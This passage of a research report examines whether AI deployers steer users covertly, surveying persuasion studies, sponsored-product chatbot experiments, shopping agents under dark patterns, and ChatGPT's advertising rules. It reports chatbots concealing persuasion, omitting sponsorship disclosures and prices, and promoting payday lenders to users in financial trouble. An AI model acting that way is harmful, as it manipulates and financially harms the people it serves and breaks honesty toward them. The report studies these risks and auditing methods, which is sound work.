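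One explanation is that people can discount someone else's argument once they know it is partisan, but when they are writing, they see only a suggested fragment and judge it mainly by whether it fits their sentence. If so, a company could disclose its writing tool's slant in a notice and lose little of its influence. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings may have to appear next to the suggestions.

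### Eight weeks of covert argument

The writing experiments lasted minutes and made everyone think about the chosen issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

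Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The covert effect is so small that it could be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a standard error of about 0.04. Adjusting for people's earlier views would make the estimate more precise. Even if the true effect were two standard errors above the estimate, at about 0.12, it would be only a third of the open effect.

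### What open argument can do

The large effect of the open conversation fits other evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. People rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved the ratings, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

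| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 14 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

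The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A company that used its model for open persuasion therefore could not rely on users to catch its errors, but it would have little reason to worry about those errors.

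Conversations also changed how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence, even though the canvassers came from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the policies again, usually ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

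Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. If persuasive ability were a good guide to which company will steer its users politically, Anthropic would be the most likely to do so and xAI the least likely.

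### Reconciling the results

The covert chatbot argued only when a user raised the policy, whereas everyone in the writing experiments spent several minutes on the issue. Suppose one user in ten discussed the policy with the chatbot, and each of them moved by 0.34 standard deviations, about as much as people did after an open conversation. The average shift across all users would be 0.034 standard deviations, which is what Velez and colleagues found. Covert argument could therefore strongly influence the users who encounter it while having almost no effect on the group average.

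Secrecy itself probably did not weaken the hidden influence. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested different versions of an AI that talks people out of conspiracy theories. Telling people the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and neither did removing its instruction to persuade while still letting it present facts and counterarguments. Only the version without facts and reasoned counterarguments clearly did worse. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about the number of claims, since a chatbot that has to hide its purpose gets few chances to make its case at length.

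The timing of the measurements also matters. The writing experiments measured opinions right after the task, before any shift could fade. In the eight-week study, someone who met a covert argument in the second week had more than a month to forget it. The open conversation came last, so its effect had less time to fade. Repetition might offset some of the fading, but Williams-Ceci's experiments did not test repeated use.

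Users of the writing assistant also worked its suggestions into a statement of their own, whereas users of the covert chatbot read a reply and could move on. The comparison with the list of arguments suggests this difference matters, but it is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap between the effects in Jakesch and colleagues' survey and those of the covert chatbot.

The difference in exposure seems the most important of these, and it also limits what the writing experiments show about everyday life. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft and refine text. But most of what people write is about routine matters like meetings and deliveries, not political issues like the death penalty. A slanted assistant would therefore rarely have political text to slant, and its average effect on political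 opinion might be as small as the covert chatbot's.

### What a deployer could gain

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, names getting people's attention as one of several obstacles to AI persuasion in the real world, and thinks changing a view they already hold is even harder. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is too small to transform campaigning.

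A deployer is in a better position because its users come to it, but they come for their own purposes, such as finding a soup recipe. The deployer can wait for a user to raise a political subject, which limits the effect, or raise one itself, which makes the steering easier to notice. The large effects of open conversations are therefore not a good estimate of what the deployer would gain by steering covertly.

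Even so, a small effect could matter to a deployer on some issues. If 20 million voters used a chatbot and it moved 1% of them on a referendum about regulating AI companies, that would be 200,000 people, which could matter a lot to the deployer if the vote was close. On most political questions the deployer has no comparable interest, and discovery would anger users, legislators and probably its own staff. In the profit condition, g is close to zero for most issues and possibly large for a few that affect the company directly. If incentives explain steering, we should look for it on those few issues.

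In these experiments too, researchers wrote the instructions, but a deployer could write similar ones in minutes. If technical ability were enough to lead to covert political persuasion, it should already be common. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that no evidence of real-world effects has appeared, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. This is some evidence that ability isn't enough, but covert persuasion is also the hardest kind for outsiders to detect.

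### Deliberate slant and inherited bias

Jakesch and colleagues warn that a model may be opinionated by accident. Mor Naaman, a co-author of both writing studies, called this influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Under this report's definition, it is manipulation only if a company intends the slant or knowingly leaves it in place.

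ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when the question described it as existing, but only about 34% of the time when the same trade-off was framed as new. Their advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias of this kind. The policy bias more likely comes from similar training than from separate decisions to steer users, because several chatbots share it and companies have no obvious reason to defend whatever policy is in force.

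Refusals can create a slant too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that supply persuasive AI could influence a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes ten test runs, done while preparing its disclosure experiment, in which an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-terra, was asked to argue for a flat tax rate even if it meant higher taxes for people on lower incomes. The model refused in five of the runs and in one case offered a comparison of tax approaches instead. OpenAI may have no view on flat taxes, since a general rule against political campaigning, applied inconsistently by the model, would produce the same result.

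An auditor could look for deliberate slant by putting the same political questions to the consumer product and to the underlying model without the company's system prompt. A slant that appears only in the product suggests that the company's instructions caused it, although other differences, such as web search, could also be the cause. The test would miss a slant that the company had deliberately trained into the model. A sudden shift on a single issue that matters to the company would be a more suspicious sign of such training than a broad tendency present since release, but the answers alone would not establish intent.

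### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they track and what they will do if a model develops one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on persuasion.

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating how persuasive its models were, although recent ones had reached "medium" risk on its own scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three other areas of severe risk. When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society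 and regulators.

The limits on campaigning and the misuse investigations are aimed at people who use OpenAI's products, not at OpenAI. The Model Spec is more relevant because it sets out how the models should behave. Its rules could restrain OpenAI as well as its customers, and publishing them gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. But OpenAI writes the document and can revise it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it partly as a target and does not claim that OpenAI's models already follow it perfectly.

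Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped the subject. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. The company told Axios that its new tests include human participants, and the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues are part of this work. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory.

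The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under "Misuse", alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. It addresses misuse with security measures, which protect a model from theft, and deployment measures, which limit what people can do with it. These make sense against a fraudster or a foreign government, but they would not prevent Google from instructing its own model to favour a policy. A slight slant in everyday answers might also never count as high-stakes.

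Both frameworks mainly address ability. A test can show that a model is persuasive enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it does not examine what the company itself would gain by using the model this way. Google also decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the latest version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability.

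## Chatbots told to favour sponsored products: the experiments

Commercial steering should be easier than political steering. Users come to a shopping assistant wanting a recommendation and may act on it within minutes, whereas a chatbot that covertly argues about economic policy has to wait for the user to mention the subject. Researchers can also measure commercial steering by what people choose, which is better evidence than what they say in a survey.

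### Two thousand readers choose a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose a book to receive. The catalogue contained 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

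The first of five groups used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the second group, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the third, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The fourth group used the same persuasive chatbot, but with "Sponsored" labels and a warning that it would promote some products. In the fifth, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

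| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers measured detection by asking participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

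Appearing first had little effect. The 22.4% in the search group is statistically indistinguishable from chance, although many economic models of steering assume that products in the top position sell better. Choosing a novel is a matter of taste, so readers may have had more reason to keep looking than someone buying printer paper. Moving from search to chat made no reliable difference either, but instructing the chatbot to persuade produced a large increase.

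Salvi and colleagues also analysed how the chatbots persuaded people. The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and often tied it to the reader's stated tastes. They also gave warnings and lukewarm remarks about the other books, which predicted a sponsored choice better than anything they said in favour of the sponsored one. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. The chatbots rarely gave demonstrably false praise, but they often gave plausible praise with no basis in the catalogue. A regulator would have an easier case against false praise than against a chatbot that is unenthusiastic about the alternatives.

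The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning than without them. The labels may have helped somewhat, but the difference could be due to chance, as a rough 95% range runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The comparison is also slightly weaker than a single randomised experiment, because the labelled group took part in February 2026 and the unlabelled group in January.

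Detection accuracy was only 35.1% even though the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that a disclosed promotion did not count as bias. If so, the figure understates how many people understood what was happening.

In these results, labelling reduced persuasion by at most about 12 points, while concealment reduced it by 20.5. A company deploying a chatbot to sell sponsored products would apparently do better to promote them enthusiastically under a label than to promote them secretly, and the label would also reduce its legal risk.

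### What concealment costs

The concealed chatbot was harder to detect mainly because it persuaded less. It wrote only 29 extra words about each sponsored book and used personal appeals about half as often. These and other measured differences in its language account for over 90% of the drop in persuasiveness.

Concealment cut the gain in sponsored choices, measured against the 20% expected by chance, from 41 percentage points to 21. It also cut detection accuracy by almost half. If the chance of public discovery were proportional to detection accuracy, g and d in the profit condition would both fall by about half, and so would the net gain. Steering that was profitable in the open would then earn about half as much in secret, and steering that lost money in the open would still lose money, so a deployer would have no reason to conceal the steering.

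That assumption is a poor one, though, because the public can still discover steering that individual users fail to notice. Each user sees only her own conversation. In the concealed condition, 14.6% of participants suspected some bias. At that rate, a chatbot with a million users would have 146,000 suspicious ones. Few of them could prove anything, but their complaints might prompt a journalist or a regulator to investigate.

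Comparing many conversations can also reveal steering that no single user could see. An auditor who knew which products were sponsored would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40.7% by comparing about 75 shoppers using the steered chatbot with 75 using a neutral one. In practice, she would rarely know the sponsors or have a neutral version of the chatbot.

People inside the business know much more than users do. Sponsors will pay only if they believe they are buying influence, engineers write the instructions, and managers see the sales results. An instruction to avoid detection would be especially damaging if it leaked or came out in a lawsuit, because it would show intent. Concealment may therefore reduce d less than it reduces detection by users, and it may also increase F.

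Salvi and colleagues also tested how participants responded to learning which books were sponsored. They first let participants keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be due to chance.

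This reaction is mild, but it is weak evidence about L, the profit a company loses after discovery, because the experiment lasted one session and did not measure whether people would come back. A reader may keep a novel that still looks good but never trust the chatbot again.

### Advertisements woven into ordinary answers

Most people who use a general-purpose chatbot are not shopping, so whoever deploys it may want to mention products in answers about other things. For *Ads That Talk Back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that did this with products chosen to suit each user, and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones.

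Adding advertisements also lowered performance by only roughly 2% on certain benchmarks, according to *Ads that Talk Back*. If everyday answers suffer no more than that, users would have little reason to leave over poor service.

### Do models follow a sponsor's instructions?

A deployer's ability to steer users also depends on whether its model follows instructions to do so. In the first version of their paper, from April 2026, Wu and colleagues reported large differences between models. In their main flight-booking test, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time. When the customer appeared to be poor, it still did so 80% of the time, compared with 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

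In a second test, the customer had already chosen a non-sponsoring airline and wanted to book. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, it brought up a sponsored alternative about 94% of the time. Across all the models that raised such an alternative, the replies did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases and left out the price in 21%. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights. As with the books, the models steered customers mainly through what they mentioned or left out.

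Two further tests show that models are hard to rank by trustworthiness. In one, a student asked for help with a maths problem, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote tutoring services when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model tried to solve the problem, but Gemini 3 Pro also promoted a tutoring service in 39% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.5 in 25%. GPT-5.1 never did.

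In the other test, the user was in serious financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted them in at most 1% of its answers. Every other model promoted them in more than 60%, including GPT-5.1, which had done little to promote the tutoring sponsor.

In the eBook experiment, however, Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference between the five models in any condition. Claude Opus 4.5 persuaded readers about as well as the rest. This is probably because the instructions were explicit and steering a reader to a different good novel does little harm. A model's own restraint seems to protect users mainly when the harm is obvious, and most commercial steering is not that harmful.

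A deployer such as a booking company could also steer its customers towards sponsored products while trying not to. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, both models recommended the sponsored flight more than they did without that instruction, often more than 90% of the time.

The wording of a deployer's instructions can matter a great deal. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, telling the questioning model that the platform profited from one product, while asking it to remain helpful, changed none of the choices in 40 simulated cases. When the model was explicitly told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the sponsored product's share of choices rose from 40% to 70%. This left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. Even so, another model that checked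 20 of the slanted conversations judged every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said.

### What a user can do about it

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests by Wu and colleagues on ten open-weight models, whose weights are publicly available, and two older OpenAI models. The ten open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight 46.9% of the time. This fell to 1.0% when the researchers added a short request to the customer's message, asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest one with an acceptable schedule. For the two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

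The title overstates the table's importance. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, without mentioning a table, was enough to reduce the rate to 2.4% for the ten models. Telling the model to ignore any instruction to favour sponsors reduced it to 3.7%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate at 20.1%. The most effective requests told the model exactly how to choose, which left little room for the sponsor's influence.

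This defence therefore works best for products that a customer can compare on price. A reader who wants an absorbing novel can't state a rule that identifies one. The test also gave the model a complete and honest list of two flights. If a booking site left the cheaper flight off the list, a table would only make the remaining choices look more trustworthy. These requests also help only customers who suspect steering or are in the habit of asking for comparisons.

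Maier and colleagues did not try the requests on the payday-loan test, where they might have been most useful. The ten models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 answers, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. A program counted these promotions by searching for the lenders' names and similar phrases, so it would also have counted warnings against the lenders. A manual check suggested this rarely happened.

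The exact rates in such studies are less trustworthy than the large differences between conditions, because another language model usually judges whether an answer recommends the sponsored product. Maier and colleagues used three different judge models on the same 1,000 answers from the ten chatbot models and got rates of 47%, 65% and 71%. With all three judges, the request for a table brought the rate below 2%.

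In the replication, the researchers also varied the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model hardly responded to how much the company stood to earn, so the company's incentive has to act through the people who decide what instructions to write.

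### When an AI agent does the shopping

Some users now let an AI agent browse a shop's website and place the order for them, and the shop can try to steer the agent. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine imitation online marketplaces, where each task had exactly one product that best met the user's request. In the neutral version of a marketplace, agents based on five families of models bought that product 78.6% of the time. When the researchers turned on eight familiar sales techniques, such as sponsored placement, false urgency and fees that appear late in the purchase, the agents bought the best product only 17.3% of the time, although the products and their prices were the same.

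Sponsored placement was the most powerful single technique. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason only briefly, always bought the best product in the general shop when all the techniques were off, but did so only 63.3% of the time with sponsored placement alone. In a separate test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results, and purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60 attempts. The agents had looked at this product in 45 of 60 attempts when it was in its normal position, so the move mostly changed whether they bought it after seeing it.

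This effect is much stronger than that of the top position on the eBook readers, but the amount of reasoning explains part of the difference. In *CAVEAT*, allowing GPT-5.6 Sol to reason at length raised its success rate in the general shop from 51.7% to 90% with all eight techniques turned on. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) likewise found that an item's position affected agents' choices mainly when the agents reasoned little. These agents inspected more listings than human shoppers do and were less put off by a low rank.

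Reasoning at length does not fully protect models from being steered. In a larger shop with 2,112 versions of a product, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned at length but failed in all 50 attempts because it never looked past the first of 88 pages of results, though it had succeeded 90% of the time in the neutral version. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on subtler design cues and found them more responsive than the people in the original human experiment. Reasoning changed which cues influenced the models most, but the cues still influenced them.

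*CAVEAT* probably exaggerates the harm that an average shop would cause, because its marketplaces never promoted the best product, whereas a real shop sometimes does. The shop does the steering in these tests, so the results do not directly show what an agent's deployer can do. They do show that a deployer can expose its users to steering without writing biased instructions, by limiting how much the agent reasons. The deployer pays for that reasoning, so it could save money by allowing less. If it also owns the shop or earns commission there, it has a second reason to do so.

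The deployer can also protect its users. Li and colleagues made agents write down the user's goal before browsing and check their decision before buying. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the larger shop from 0% to 80%. With the same steps, the weaker Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% in the standard tests.

Whom an agent works for may also matter. Another 2026 paper by Wadi and Ma, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, varied whom a shopping agent answered to, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. According to Wadi and Ma's subtitle, the assigned role induces sponsorship bias, which fits what Wu and colleagues found when they told models to serve the customer or the company.

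### Small stakes and borrowed instructions

The eBook experiment leaves little doubt that current chatbots can steer people's choices when told to, but it is much less certain how far the 61.2% figure would fall in a real shop. About two thirds of the participants preferred $1 to the book they had just chosen, though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. They evidently did not care much which book they got, and people who care little about a choice are easy to steer. Someone spending $1,500 of her own money on a laptop would probably read reviews elsewhere and ask a friend.

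The catalogue also made steering unusually easy. The researchers took it from two lists of readers' favourite books of recent decades, so nearly any title was a reasonable recommendation. In contrast, a manufacturer may pay the highest commission on a product that sells poorly without it, and such a product would be harder to recommend and cause more complaints.

Some features of real shops would make steering more effective. Salvi and colleagues point out that they chose the sponsored books at random, whereas an advertiser could promote each product to the people most likely to want it. Users may also come to trust an assistant that has served them well for months, although repeated disappointments could make them more sceptical.

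Findings about particular models go out of date quickly. Maier and colleagues expected GPT-4o to recommend the sponsored flight about 71% of the time, based on figures from Wu and colleagues, but they measured 45%. They suspect OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime without renaming it. A similar change could suddenly alter how well a booking company can steer customers with a model built by someone else.

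Researchers wrote the instructions in all of these chatbot tests, so the results are evidence of ability only. Companies can learn far more than researchers about what steering would earn. A company whose chatbot serves millions of shoppers could run the eBook experiment on real purchases of laptops or flights within days, and would not have to publish the results.

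## Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals: what was deployed

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and has had both shoppers and advertisers since then. It promises that the ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, a commitment it calls answer independence. Outsiders have so far checked only part of this promise.

### From a last resort to a billion dollars a year

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought of ads as a "last resort" (Marschall, *Ads in Chats*, 2026). The same year he called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026).

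But OpenAI needed money. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT* puts its 2025 revenue at about $13 billion and cites internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025, only a reported 35 million (about 4%) had a Plus or Pro subscription, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. OpenAI has to pay for the computing power used to answer everyone else.

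PPC Land reported that OpenAI declared a "code red" on 2 December 2025 and postponed ads and several other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT itself. OpenAI apparently cared more about keeping its users than about a few weeks of ad revenue. It announced the ads on 16 January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*).

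OpenAI publicly justifies the ads as a way to support access to ChatGPT. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's mission was to benefit humanity, not just "humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). This justification is compatible with the financial motive, since both give OpenAI a reason to earn revenue from people who don't subscribe.

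OpenAI's test of ads in ChatGPT began on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. The more expensive plans have no ads. By 11 August ads had reached Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced an expansion to 31 more countries a week later. By 21 October over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

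OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Averaged over more than a billion weekly users, including those who see no ads, that is less than $1 per person per year, while a Go subscriber pays $96. According to The Daily Upside, OpenAI said in April that it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. The company also has to justify an $852 billion valuation before an expected share offering, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026).

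### How an ad reaches the screen

A ChatGPT advertiser writes a "context hint" of up to 280 characters describing the conversations its ad would suit, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). Advertisers do not bid on search terms. OpenAI's system compares the user's conversation with this hint, the ad's text and the page the ad links to. If the user has personalised ads turned on, the system can also use past chats and information about the user stored in ChatGPT's memory.

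In October OpenAI published its own account of the process. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs the auctions and serves the ads.

Qiu and Mei describe the auction as second-price and weighted by relevance. In such an auction, the system usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score, so an irrelevant ad needs a very high bid to win. Suppose a user asks about hiking boots. A general sports shop bids $3 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and a boot shop bids $2 with a relevance of 0.9. The boot shop wins because its weighted bid is 1.8 and the sports shop's is 1.2. It pays the lowest price that would still have beaten its rival, which is 1.2/0.9, or about $1.33 per click.

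OpenAI now emphasizes relevance somewhat less. When the test began, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said the most relevant ad would come first. OpenAI's current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, also mentions bids and "expected relevance and outcomes". In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or aim for an outcome such as a purchase, so OpenAI has reason to learn which users are likely to buy.

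The ad appears below the answer with a label. Since October OpenAI has also tested ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

### What answer independence covers

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that these are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". According to OpenAI's help page, ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and ChatGPT cannot see an ad unless the user asks about it.

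This design offers real protection, because a model that doesn't know which ad will appear cannot tailor its answer to that ad. But even with the systems separated, OpenAI could break its promise by favouring advertisers through the system prompt, or by training the model on some measure that rises with ad revenue.

The promise is also narrower than a promise of impartiality. Qiu and Mei note that OpenAI has been building a checkout system for purchases inside ChatGPT. A company that earns a commission on such purchases has a reason to recommend some sellers over others, even if nobody buys an ad. Such favoritism would seem to violate the statement about helpfulness but not the one about ads.

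In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. Answer independence presumably does not apply to these conversations, since the business is paying for them. The eBook experiment, in which a persuasive chatbot got 61.2% of readers to choose sponsored books, is more relevant to these agents than to ChatGPT's ordinary answers, although users who talk to an agent have at least chosen to talk to a seller.

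### What outsiders have tested

In 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa audited ChatGPT's ads in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that ChatGPT shows ads below the answer, separate from the text it generates. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa also discuss who sees the ads in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

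The audit therefore supports the promise about placement, but it does not settle whether advertising changes the answers, because a biased answer could appear above a properly labelled ad. Pouryousef and colleagues know of no other audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, and nobody seems to have published a test of the answers for such bias.

An auditor could run such a test because free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and tools. The auditor would assign some accounts to see ads and others not to, then ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from every account. If ChatGPT normally names a brand in 30% of answers, the auditor would need about 1,400 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%.

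But that comparison would miss a bias that OpenAI applied to everyone. To find such a bias, the auditor could track how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after it starts advertising. Companies often start advertising when they launch a product, so she would also need to track similar companies that do not advertise.

OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence about whether ads bias ChatGPT's answers, because users cannot lose trust over a bias they haven't noticed.

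### The rules that loosened

In January and February OpenAI said ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports four changes to the rules between March and August, and OpenAI has since made another.

| Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| April | OpenAI stops blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice |
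| July | The policy lists the kinds of health and finance advertisers that may qualify |
| 10 August | The policy covers housing and job listings |
| By 20 November | Licensed American lawyers may advertise, which the August policy prohibited |

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) has separate rules for who may advertise and where ads may appear. A health insurer in the United States can advertise if OpenAI approves it, and its ad could appear below a general question about how insurance works. However, no ad of any kind should appear in a conversation with a woman who is worried about her husband's cancer. The policy also excludes conversations that show grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

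OpenAI lets approved American lenders advertise personal loans but bans ads for debt settlement and credit repair. Its placement rules should keep lenders' ads away from users who describe serious financial trouble, as the user in the payday-loan experiments did. The rules may not keep those ads away from someone who is in trouble but only asks for the quickest way to borrow $500.

It is unclear how well the placement rules work. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial questions on 23 July and received ads with 26% of them, including 29% of the healthcare questions. Search Engine Journal explains that the healthcare ads do not show a breach of the rules, because the sample consisted of commercial questions and not personal health conversations. About 14% of the ads were no more relevant to the question they appeared under than to a randomly chosen question,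 so some ads are poorly matched.

OpenAI has also changed other limits on ads. An earlier version of the help page ruled out ads for logged-out users and after image generation, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI's public pages still show ChatGPT ads as a U.S. test*. The current version describes ads in both cases. OpenAI originally excluded ads near "health", but its help page now says "personal health". The February announcement still has the original wording, although OpenAI added an update to it in August.

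Targeting has become more precise too. Advertisers can upload customers' email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), which summarises a test by 404 Media. Advertisers can target a list only if at least 25,000 users match, and they cannot see who matched. These limits are consistent with OpenAI's promise in February to prevent narrow targeting, but targeting uploaded lists goes well beyond matching ads to the topic of a conversation.

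These changes don't break OpenAI's promise about answers, and the company had said from the start that it would expand as its safeguards matured. Still, their pattern fits the incentive explanation, because OpenAI had the technology to run both the ads it allowed and the ads it held back. It has opened its platform to lawyers, lenders and insurers, who pay some of the highest prices in search advertising. It still bans political ads, which would probably bring in much less money and a good deal of trouble. It also did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, where privacy law is stricter.

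### What rivals chose

OpenAI's rivals have similar models but have made different decisions about ads. The table gives the date of the latest evidence because these decisions change quickly.

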